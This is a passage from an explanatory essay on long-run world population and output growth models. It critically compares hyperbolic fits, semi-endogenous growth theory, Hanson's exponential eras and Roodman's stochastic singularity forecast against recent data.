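Population has probably already passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The UN projection for July 2026 is 8.30 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but with about 70 million people added each year, they should also pass 8.23 billion well before 2030. The predicted collapse has no demographic basis. It follows from the square root in the formula, which makes the years after 2030 a mirror image of the years before. The UN instead expects more than 10 billion people in 2062.

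A more basic problem with the fit is that it dates the slowdown in growth more than thirty years too late, even though the curve follows the number of people closely for three centuries. On the modified curve, population grows by about 1.3% a year in 1963 and fastest, at about 1.6%, in the late 1990s. Actual growth peaked at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963, according to Our World in Data, and had been falling for decades by the 1990s.

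Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, tested for hyperbolic growth using growth rates. If growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity, so the date can be estimated from the data without choosing it beforehand. In a set of 206 estimates covering 12,000 years, they found this pattern for only about 290 years, with a singularity in 2026. The pattern ended roughly six decades ago, when the growth rate started to fall. The start of the hyperbolic period is uncertain because they smoothed scattered estimates from several sources before calculating the rates, but its end falls in the era of good population records.

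Bradshaw (2026) also divides the record into a phase in which larger populations grew faster and a later phase in which larger populations grew more slowly. Extending the later phase gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Yakovenko's maximum is a third lower and about forty years earlier. Unlike the UN's projections, neither curve includes births and deaths by age. The gap between the two results is a good reason to distrust curves extended past a change of trend.

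### Why smaller families matter for the growth of output

The slowdown followed what demographers call the demographic transition. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies first reduced death rates while birth rates stayed high, so population grew unusually fast. Then birth rates fell too. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) reports that global fertility has halved, from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.3 now.

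Several changes lowered birth rates. When nearly all children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want, and contraception makes it easier to stop there. Education and paid work for women increase the income they give up when they spend time on childcare. Parents who expect their children to need long schooling also tend to have fewer and spend more on each. A shortage of food or land doesn't explain the decline, since rich countries could feed many more children than their people choose to have.

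That choice breaks the link from output to population in Kremer's model. Better technology still raises output, but much of the gain now goes to higher income per person. Between 1973 and 2019, world output in Roodman's series rose 4.6-fold while population did not quite double.

The blogger Scott Alexander made this the centre of a widely read 2019 essay. He plotted the time the world economy took to double and found that it had been shrinking on a path to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. He argued that population had been driving technology, so once population stopped growing hyperbolically, output had to as well. Machines made up for some of the missing labour, since a tractor does the work of many farmhands. But building more tractors did not speed up invention the way adding people had, because tractors don't come up with ideas.

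On this account, the world can no longer reliably turn money into researchers. More money now mostly pays for sending a larger share of a slow-growing population to university. Alexander suggested that AI could provide a new way to turn money into researchers and make growth hyperbolic again, even if each system was not much smarter than a person.

The overall logic is sound, but some of Alexander's evidence for it is weaker than he made it look. He wrote that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with the right data would each have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. But AI Impacts got dates from 1700 to 2100 by extrapolating from different periods, and Yakovenko's fit to population data from before 1700 puts the singularity in 3130. Alexander's graph, like Roodman's, also depends on the date chosen to count back from. The turn around 1960 looks sharper with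 2020 than it would with 2100.

The timing is also a problem. World output growth slowed after 1973, but fewer births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of inventors until the 1990s, so something else must explain the slowdown of the 1970s. Alexander noted that most new technology comes from a few rich countries, where population growth had slowed earlier, and that a rising share of their people went into research. He claimed only that population and technology should move roughly together over very large changes in scale.

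Recent evidence also suggests that ageing countries innovate more in at least one respect. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found more labour-saving patents, more high-tech activity and faster productivity growth where birth rates were lower. To get closer to cause and effect, they compared countries that had lost different numbers of people in the Second World War. The scarcity of young workers, more than the size of the population, seemed to produce the result. Employers who cannot find young workers have a reason to pay for machines to do the work instead.

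This contradicts Kremer's mechanism less directly than it seems to. A country with few young people can adopt or adapt ideas from elsewhere, so comparing countries cannot show what happens when the whole world has fewer people. But the comparison does suggest that headcount leaves out a lot, because the incentive to invent changes too.

### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate, n, whatever happens to output. Kremer's general equation can then describe the period after the break:

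growth rate of A = c·N^λ·A^(−β)

N now stands for research effort. As before, λ measures the returns to that effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. N^λ grows at a rate of λn, which pushes technological growth up. If technology grows at a rate g, then A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of βg, which pushes it down. The two effects cancel when

g = λn/β

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, a theory Charles Jones developed in 1995. Technology comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. The rate g is also stable. If technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows until it returns to that rate.

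A one-off increase in research raises the level of technology lastingly but its growth rate only temporarily. If a country doubles the share of its people who do research, technology grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate, at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the United States, the returns ratio λ/β is about 0.32. Technology then grows by about 1.4% a year when research effort grows by 4.3%. If research effort grows only as fast as world population does now, 0.83% a year, technological growth eventually falls to about 0.27%. With Kremer's returns ratio of 2, the same growth in research effort would support technological growth of almost 1.7%. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on the returns ratio as on the population projection.

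The 4.3% comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the paper behind the estimate of β. In it, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces. They found that since the 1930s, US research effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that pace, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. It grew slightly more slowly than that, so productivity growth fell by nearly half.

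Averages for a whole economy could be misleading, for instance if researchers had moved into fields whose benefits don't show up in economic statistics. The four economists therefore also looked at individual technologies with a clear measure of progress. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

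Research productivity as defined here would fall even if every researcher kept adding the same fixed amount to technology, because each addition would be a smaller percentage of a growing total. The figures therefore do not show that researchers achieve less in absolute terms. Constant additions correspond to β = 1, which still allows hyperbolic growth in Kremer's model. The estimate is worrying because it puts β so far above 1.

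With constant research effort, technology would keep improving without limit, but its growth would slow a great deal. With β at 3.1 and technology now growing by 1.4% a year, the growth rate would halve in 23 years and fall to about a quarter of a percent after a century. After a thousand years, technology would be a little over three times today's level.

A shrinking population is worse. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, published in 2022, Jones pointed out that standard growth models assume a constant or growing population, although women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. If research effort declines exponentially, the total amount of research ever done is finite, and so is technology. Its final level, relative to today's, is

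(1 + βg/(λd))^(1/β)

where g is the current growth rate of technology and d is the yearly rate of decline in research effort. With β at 3.1, λ at 1, g at 1.4% and d at 1%, technology never rises above about 1.7 times its present level. With Kremer's λ of 1.2 and β of 0.6, the limit is still only about 2.4 times. Jones called this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a book on population decline: living standards stop rising while the population slowly disappears.

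The result assumes that the population decline never ends and that the number of people limits the amount of research. Neither assumption has to hold for centuries. For example, a larger share of people could become researchers, although that share cannot exceed 100%. Still, the model shows how far the modern economy is from hyperbolic growth. The same equation for ideas gives accelerating growth when higher output leads to a larger population, steady growth when research effort grows at a fixed rate, and stagnation when research effort shrinks.

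### The puzzle of steady growth in income per person

The demographic explanation doesn't account for steady growth in the richest countries. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, even though world population kept growing hyperbolically until the 1960s. If more people meant faster technological progress, American growth should have sped up for most of that time.

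Hyperbolic models imply an acceleration that has not happened. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and world population has risen more than sevenfold since 1820. Maddison's figures put US growth per person at about 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1870, so under this model it should now be above 9%. If the growth rate of total output is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55 (the exponent B), a hundredfold increase in the world economy should have raised its growth rate more than twelvefold.

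"Steady" is a slight exaggeration. On Maddison's figures, US growth per person rose to 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1913 and to almost 2.5% between 1950 and 1973, then fell back to around 2%. Britain was richer than the United States in 1820, and British income per person grew by only a little over 1% a year up to 1913. Growth in whichever country was richest therefore accelerated somewhat during the nineteenth century and has been roughly constant since about 1900. The puzzle still holds for the past century or so, because population growth was speeding up for the first sixty years of that period.

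If ideas get harder to find, most of the gap disappears. With Kremer's λ of 1.2, a sevenfold rise in population since 1820 multiplies the flow of ideas by about 11. With his β of 0.6, and US income per person as a rough measure of technology, a nearly thirtyfold rise in technology divides that flow by about 7.5. Growth should then have risen by only about half, from 1.3% to 1.9%, which is close to what happened. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kremer chose λ and β partly to reproduce modern growth of 2%.

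Even then, the steadiness of growth per person looks like a coincidence. Research effort has grown much faster than population because people spent more years in school and a larger share of them went into research. Jones estimated in 2002 that these two changes accounted for about 80% of US growth per person between 1950 and 1993. Both must eventually stop, because years in school are limited by lifespan and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. Semi-endogenous theory doesn't explain why these temporary increases should have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas so evenly for so long.

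Other growth theories mostly assume the steady growth they are supposed to explain. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, the standard starting point for economists, technology grows at a constant rate set outside the model. Romer's model of 1990 includes research, but it sets β to zero, so a constant research effort produces constant growth forever. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950, which in Romer's model should have raised growth about fivefold. Semi-endogenous models get a constant rate by assuming that population grows exponentially, which it has never done over the long run.

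Exponential growth requires B to be exactly zero, so an economist who extrapolates 2% growth for another century also relies on a special case. Data since 1900 support that case for income per person in the leading countries, but older data on population and world output do not.

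## Growth as a series of exponential eras: Hanson's model of 2000

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998; revised in 2000, the date later writers usually cite), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted a model of growth to two million years of world output. The model has separate eras for foraging, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Growth can be exponential for thousands of years at a time and still accelerate over the whole record, because the economy occasionally switches to a faster rate. Hanson used the model to forecast another switch.

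Most of the data came from DeLong, who estimated ancient incomes from population growth, a method he explained at Equitable Growth. He relied on the pattern between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. Ancient populations grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year, so his estimates of ancient income per person are almost constant, and his early output figures are roughly population multiplied by a fixed amount.

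For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Given a population of about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, these estimates imply that population doubled every 220,000 years in the first interval and every 250,000 in the second. The growth rate was nearly constant by this measure, but the estimate for the whole foraging era is based on only these two intervals.

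### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simpler version is a sum:

y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term has its own doubling time, D, and starting size, c. A fast term starts out tiny compared with the slow ones but eventually overtakes them, and total output then grows at that term's rate. In the fitted model, the industrial term doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Two centuries earlier it was about a ten-thousandth of its 1903 size, too small to affect the total.

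Roodman points out that, taken literally, the model implies that all the later revolutions were already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at different sizes and speeds. If the industrial term is traced back to the early fifteenth century, it is worth less than one person's subsistence. Hanson more sensibly interprets each term as a new sector that starts small within the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate as it takes over.

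The sum needed four terms to fit well, and one of them doubles every 58 years and matches no obvious era. Hanson concluded that it was there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a sum of three terms allows. He therefore tried a second version in which the speed of each transition can vary. If x₁ is the old economy and x₂ the new one, output is

y = (x₁^p + x₂^p)^(1/p)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. When p = 1, output is the sum of the two economies. When p is very large, output equals the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. When p is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The growth rate of output is always an average of the two economies' growth rates, weighted by x₁^p and x₂^p.

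| Era | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest from | Doubling time, three-era CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no clear match) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted p is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, so farming replaced hunting. He argues that farming and industry instead helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farms.

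With a p of 0.094, the weight on industry rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234. This implies that the Industrial Revolution is only half over and that growth should still be climbing towards 11.6% a year, a rate world output has never reached. A transition spread over more than four centuries is also hard to distinguish from the smooth acceleration that the eras were supposed to replace.

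### How well the eras fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-term sum, 1.7% for the three-era version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The first two figures look too small to be errors in output itself. In Roodman's series, output rose by about half between 1 and 1000 CE, but a term that doubles every 860 years more than doubles over that period. The curve must therefore be off by about 20% at one or both dates. The figures are more useful for ranking the models than as margins of error.

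Even the ranking makes the exponential eras look better than they should, because both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. There are only 54 data points, and the errors come in long runs (Hanson noticed unexplained fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years), so the series contains less independent information than 54 points would suggest.

Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-term sum then predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in DeLong's series. The three-era version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it had industry becoming the larger part in 2060 instead of 2020. Its industrial doubling time barely changed, and Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. This tested whether growth in an era already under way can be extrapolated,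 but not whether the model can foresee a new era.

### From past transitions to the next one

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by about as much as it had in earlier transitions. In the three-era version, the doubling time shortened by a factor of 246 at the change to farming and 144 at the change to industry. He added a comparison from biology, in which the brain size of the largest animals doubled about every 34 million years before foraging began, 152 times more slowly than the foraging economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

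Hanson estimates when the next era will begin by counting doublings of output. Output doubled 8.9 times in the foraging era and 7.6 times in the farming era. The industrial era had reached 7.6 doublings by 1976 and 8.9 by 1996, so by this measure the next era should already have begun. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next era begins in 2072. Counting only the doublings after an era becomes dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

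The four-term sum produces a much wider forecast. Its doubling times shorten by factors of about 270, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The possible start dates are 2032, 2066 and 2162, along with 1963, which has already proved wrong. The regular hundredfold jumps that make the forecast striking appear only in the three-era version, and one of them depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed.

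Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from. If the speed-up at every transition is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the chance that the third draw falls outside the range of the first two is two in three, whatever the distribution. Adding the brain data lowers this chance to one in two, but only if the growth of animal brains belongs in the same category as economic growth. Hanson admits that the two are not directly comparable.

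Someone making the forecast in 1500, knowing only the foraging and farming rates from the four-term sum, would have expected farming to last 8.7 doublings, until about 2780, and then give way to an economy that doubles every three years. In the fitted model, farming lost its lead in 1730 to a term that doubles every 58 years. The forecast date would have been wrong by about a thousand years, but that is little more than one doubling of the farming economy. A doubling now takes only about 15 years, so an error of one doubling would matter much less for the date today, but the predicted growth rate could still be as far off as it would have been in 1500.

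Hanson's projections changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he first announced the idea, Hanson (1998) projected a new era within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the later version, he was more cautious about the evidence, which "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, but he measured the doubling time in days. He restated the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster and the economy to double every week to every month. However, applying those factors to the 15-year doubling time he gave in the same article produces doubling times of three weeks to three months.

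Hanson also argued in 2008 that only an innovation affecting nearly the whole economy could produce such a jump in growth. Manufacturing was less than 10% of US output, so even radical nanotechnology would not be enough. Wages made up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he proposed machines able to replace human workers as the cause. The growth record itself does not show what the cause would be.

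In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson suggested checking the model against archaeological evidence. If the change to farming resembled the change to industry, growth should have sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a sudden leap in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden leap, but a hyperbola also implies gradual change, so they can't help to choose between the two models.

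### The two models compared

The growth rates below are calculated from the published parameters. The hyperbola has Roodman's B of 0.55 and his median singularity date of 2047.

| | Hyperbola | Four-term sum | Three-era CES | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 3 | 8 | 8 | |
| Growth per year, 1500–1700 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
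| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| 2026 | 9.0% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 3.1% (IMF forecast) |
| Next acceleration | Continuous, infinite in 2047 | New era from 2032 to 2162, doubling in under 3 weeks to 4 years | New era from 2067 to 2120, doubling in 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | |

For 1500 to 1900, neither model is clearly better. In the nineteenth century, the hyperbola rises too slowly and Hanson's series of exponentials rises too quickly. Roodman later tested whether the Industrial Revolution was improbable under his version of the hyperbolic model.

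Since 2000, all three curves have been too high, though by very different amounts. By 2026 the hyperbola's growth rate is almost three times the actual rate, while the four-term sum's growth rate is about 50% too high and no longer rising much. Part of Hanson's error comes from his use of DeLong's data, in which output grew by 3.7% a year over the twentieth century. In Roodman's data, it grew by only 3.0% a year between 1913 and 2000. Growth has been roughly steady since the 1970s, as one would expect in the middle of an era. Under a hyperbola, this steadiness requires an extra explanation, such as the fall in birth rates.

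However, if growth is steady within an era, forecasters can learn almost nothing from the current growth rate about when the era will end. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that there is no very strong reason for eras to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. He still thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable best guess. If history consists of separate eras, he considered the case for explosive growth this century somewhat weaker, but not lost.

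### Why ever faster eras also reach infinity

Roodman observes that Hanson's model, continued through a cascade of revolutions, also ends in a singularity, even though every piece of it is exponential. Suppose each era lasts for n doublings and the doubling time then shortens by a factor of r. If the present doubling time is D, the time from the start of the present era to infinity is

n·D·(1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …) = n·D·r/(r − 1)

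With 8 doublings per era, a current doubling time of 15 years and an r of 100, the present era lasts 120 years, the next one 14 months and the one after that about four days. Infinitely many eras, including the present one, fit into 121 years and a few months.

Each step can be expressed as a scale exponent: the number of times the growth rate doubles at the step, divided by the number of times output doubled in the era before. The three-era version gives 0.89 for the change to farming and 0.95 for the change to industry. In the four-term sum, the two most recent steps give 0.52 and 0.59, on either side of Roodman's 0.55. Over long enough periods, Hanson's and Roodman's models therefore describe much the same acceleration.

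Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, not to continue through an endless series of new eras. Even in a slow new era, with output doubling every two years, 20 doublings would take only 40 years and multiply output by about a million.

### Theories in which growth takes off once

Economists have mostly tried to explain the Industrial Revolution alone, with models in which an economy leaves stagnation once and then settles into modern growth. The best-known is the model in Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), which Galor later developed into unified growth theory. Like Kremer's model, it assumes that a larger population speeds up technological progress, but it adds parents who choose how many children to have and how much to educate them.

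While technology changes slowly, children learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worthwhile. Population and technology grow slowly together, and income stays near subsistence. Eventually the population is large enough, and technology changes fast enough, to make education worthwhile. Educated children then speed up technological progress, which makes education more valuable still, and the old equilibrium disappears.

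At first, faster progress lets parents afford more children, so population growth rises. Once families are well above subsistence, they put the gains into schooling instead and have fewer children. English history fits this sequence. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906, and yearly births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the 1900s.

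The switch from no schooling to schooling can happen only once, so the model contains no second take-off. After the switch, technological progress is steady if population is steady, keeps speeding up if population grows, and slows if population shrinks. Galor and Weil did not fit the model to data, so it explains the order of events but not their dates.

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, produce a single transition with a simpler model. Their economy can make the same good either on farms, which need land, or in factories, which need only labour and capital. Productivity grows by about 0.1% a year on farms and 1.2% in factories, at rates fixed outside the model. At first, factories are too unproductive to run at a profit. Farm wages stay flat because population growth absorbs every gain, so factories must eventually become profitable. Almost all workers and capital then move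 into factories within three generations, and growth in income per person settles at 2% a year.

Land has become less important, which supports this account. US farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. But the faster growth is an assumption. Hansen and Prescott chose the growth rate of factory technology to match the decades after the Second World War, and they applied the same rate throughout the farming era, when the technology was not yet in use.

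Other models leave more to chance. Roodman describes one by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, and luck helps decide which. Garfinkel later argued for a single transition on historical grounds in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

None of these theories gives a reason to expect another acceleration, but they don't rule one out. Hansen and Prescott's economy speeds up only once because it has only two technologies. If they had added a third, with faster productivity growth and no need for human labour, their model would have produced a second transition as soon as that technology became profitable.

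## Roodman's statistical model of world output, 2020

Estimating the probability of another acceleration requires a model in which history could have turned out differently. Roodman built one by adding random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so an economy restarted from 10,000 BCE might take off thousands of years earlier or later than ours did. He dated the paper June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Its data end in 2019, so the years since then provide a small test of the forecast.

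### How shocks enter the equation

Most researchers after von Foerster fitted one curve to the whole record and treated each gap between the curve and the data as an independent error. This makes little sense for a growing economy. If a plague kills a third of the population, growth resumes from the lower level, but the fit implies that output will soon return to the curve. Kremer did start each interval in his regressions from its actual population, but he used a single random error per interval, which didn't account for how an early shock changes later growth.

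A positive shock raises later output more than an equal negative shock lowers it. Suppose output is 100, growth at that size is 20% per period, and B is 1. Without shocks, output reaches 193 after three periods. An extra gain of 20 in the first period raises this by 50, to 243, while an extra loss of 20 lowers it by 44, to 149. The gap between these two effects keeps widening. A regression with one symmetrical error per interval therefore understates the chance of an early take-off.

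Roodman instead lets a small shock arrive at every instant:

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the familiar scale effect. The second, δ, is a constant rate of growth or decay that does not depend on size. Roodman calls it depreciation, since it comes out negative in his estimates. Written out in full, the equation is

dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + v·√(y·y^(1+B))·dW

where dt is a very short stretch of time, dW is a random step taken during it, and v sets the size of the shocks. The steps are independent of one another, and their variance adds up in proportion to time. The shocks of a century are simply the accumulated shocks of its moments, so the model makes consistent predictions for intervals of any length. That matters here because the first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

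The square root makes the equation solvable. Under smooth hyperbolic growth, y^(−B) falls in a straight line to zero, at which point output becomes infinite. With Roodman's choice of noise, y^(−B) moves towards zero along a type of random path that William Feller analysed in 1951 and economists later used to model interest rates. Feller's formulas give the probability distribution of output at any later date. They also allow different behaviour at zero. Roodman fitted two versions, and the one in which a path that reaches zero stays there, making output infinite, fitted better than the one in which the path bounces back.

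The drawback of this convenience is that the same B now controls both how fast the economy grows and how large its shocks are. Roodman warns that this could misstate the randomness of economic history, and his estimates suggest that it does. They imply that the random part of a year's growth had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about 10 percentage points in 2019. But in his data, yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019.

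Before applying the method to real data, Roodman tried it on simulated histories whose true B he knew. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the kind of regression Kremer used. Roodman's method was certain to have some advantage because the simulated histories came from his own equation, but the test shows how much precision the older method loses if that equation is right.

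### A median date of 2047

The preferred fit uses output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the random paths become infinite by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Roodman could reject exponential growth, which would require the scale term to be zero, in every sample.

The table compares this with his other fits. Standard errors are in brackets where he reports them.

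| Data | B | Median year of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred: output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950** | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
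| Preferred data, with uncertain figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with uncertain figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| Output per person in France | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

B is above zero in every row, and for output it stays between 0.43 and 0.63. The projected date of the singularity is much less stable. Using yearly instead of decade figures after 1950 delays it by 26 years, more than three times the standard error of the preferred fit. Roodman uses decade figures because a bad year is often followed by a rebound. His model treats every change as permanent, so the rebounds would wrongly count as evidence that growth does not rise with size. This argument is sensible,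 but he describes his preference for decade figures as mild.

The tests for errors in the data are more reassuring. Roodman took uncertainty margins from a database of historical land use, which range from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 1% in 2000. He shifted all the output figures down, then up, by amounts based on those margins. The oldest figures changed by a factor of 2.7, but the forecast date moved by only three or four years. The forecast starts from output in 2019, which is well measured, and the ancient figures affect it only through the estimates of s, B and δ. However, because he shifted all the figures in the same direction each time, the test does not cover errors that made some centuries look too rich and others too poor.

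The predicted date of the singularity recedes quickly as newer data are added. A forecaster using the preferred series through 2000 would have put it in 2031, 31 years away. By 2019 the forecast had moved to 2047, 28 years away, so the singularity had come only three years closer in 19 years. With DeLong's figures, the forecast date was 2022, which has already passed.

Population has almost the same B as output but is projected to become infinite much later, because its growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Its B of 0.56 is about half of Kremer's 1.03, even though Roodman and Kremer used many of the same ancient estimates. Both fits to output per person are poor, with the typical simulated history becoming infinite before 6600 BCE. Roodman used France as a stand-in for the most productive economies because its records go back further than most.

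### Why almost every path ends in infinity

Roodman's model makes the singularity almost certain, although he had hoped that adding chance would make it possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, the probability in the model that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

The probability of avoiding the singularity is tiny mainly because of the form of the equation. When the economy is very small, depreciation outweighs the scale effect and output tends to shrink. With the preferred estimates, the two balance at an output of about $70 million a year, enough to keep 170,000 people at subsistence. Output in 2019 was about a million times higher, so shocks would have to drive the economy almost all the way back down to avoid the singularity. The equation doesn't include energy shortages, falling birth rates or anything else that could slow a large economy, so the probability leaves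 out the risk of such events. The eight-year standard error leaves it out too, because it measures how precisely the data determine the equation's parameters, assuming that the equation is correct.

Chance makes far more difference when the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE. The median date is then 1527. In a set of 20 simulated histories, one took off by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. Roodman calls the downturns in these histories "statistical Black Deaths". Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. That is a good fit, but the histories vary so widely that many quite different records would also have passed near the middle, and Roodman chose the parameters to make the actual record likely.

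When the data are extended back to 1 million BCE, output starts at about $50 million, below the level at which the economy can sustain itself, and 98% of simulated histories never take off. In a sample of 99, one did. Taken literally, this means that our ancestors were extremely lucky. Roodman notes that only the descendants of a lucky species could run the calculation. He also offers the simpler explanation that an equation with one variable cannot describe both a million years of near-stagnation and the few millennia of growth that followed. His main reason for leaving out the earliest data is that language may have changed how ideas spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

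### Runs of errors

Roodman tested the model one date at a time. He used output at each date to calculate the range of outcomes the model allows for the next date, then noted the percentile at which actual output fell. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and knowing one should not help to predict the next.

The preferred fit passes the first test, although with only 35 observations it would have been hard to fail. It fails the second, because errors this strongly related would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. Fits to the other three samples of output data do even worse.

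Roodman then made the test stricter by fitting the model only to data from before each date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. In 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile, even though the data now included the fast growth of the preceding decades. Since 1960, output has tended to be lower than predicted, as it was in all of the last four observations, from 1990 to 2019.

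If the errors were independent, a run of three above the 90th percentile would occur among Roodman's 14 test dates only about 1% of the time. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This partly supports Hanson, whose model has a separate industrial era. The Industrial Revolution was too large and too long to be ordinary noise around a hyperbola, although it looked like a small deviation on the straight-line plot.

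The runs also undermine the forecast. Roodman's equation predicts growth from the current size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. If growth falls short for a decade, the shortfall counts as chance in the model, and the prediction for the next decade is full-speed growth. But a shortfall in one decade has usually been followed by another in the next, so something lasting must be holding growth down. A better model would carry some of the recent slowness forward and predict a later singularity.

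Long, steady deviations from predicted growth probably also explain the oversized shocks. When growth stays three percentage points below the prediction for ten years, output ends up about 26% lower than expected. A model with independent yearly shocks can produce a gap that large only if each shock is big, because small independent shocks mostly cancel out. Fitting such a model to a long deviation therefore overstates how much growth varies from year to year.

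### The forecast against growth since 2019

A smooth hyperbola gives a rough check on the forecast. With a B of 0.55 and a singularity 28 years after 2019, it starts from growth of about 6.5% a year, and after t years output should have risen by a factor of

(28/(28 − t))^(1/0.55)

which is about 1.7 by 2026. The table compares this curve with the growth rates in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), compounded from 2019.

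| Year | Smooth curve (2019 = 1) | IMF growth | IMF output (2019 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.07 | −2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2021 | 1.14 | 6.7% | 1.04 |
| 2022 | 1.23 | 3.8% | 1.08 |
| 2023 | 1.32 | 3.3% | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 1.43 | 3.4% | 1.15 |
| 2025 | 1.55 | 3.4% | 1.19 |
| 2026 | 1.69 | 3.1% (forecast) | 1.23 |

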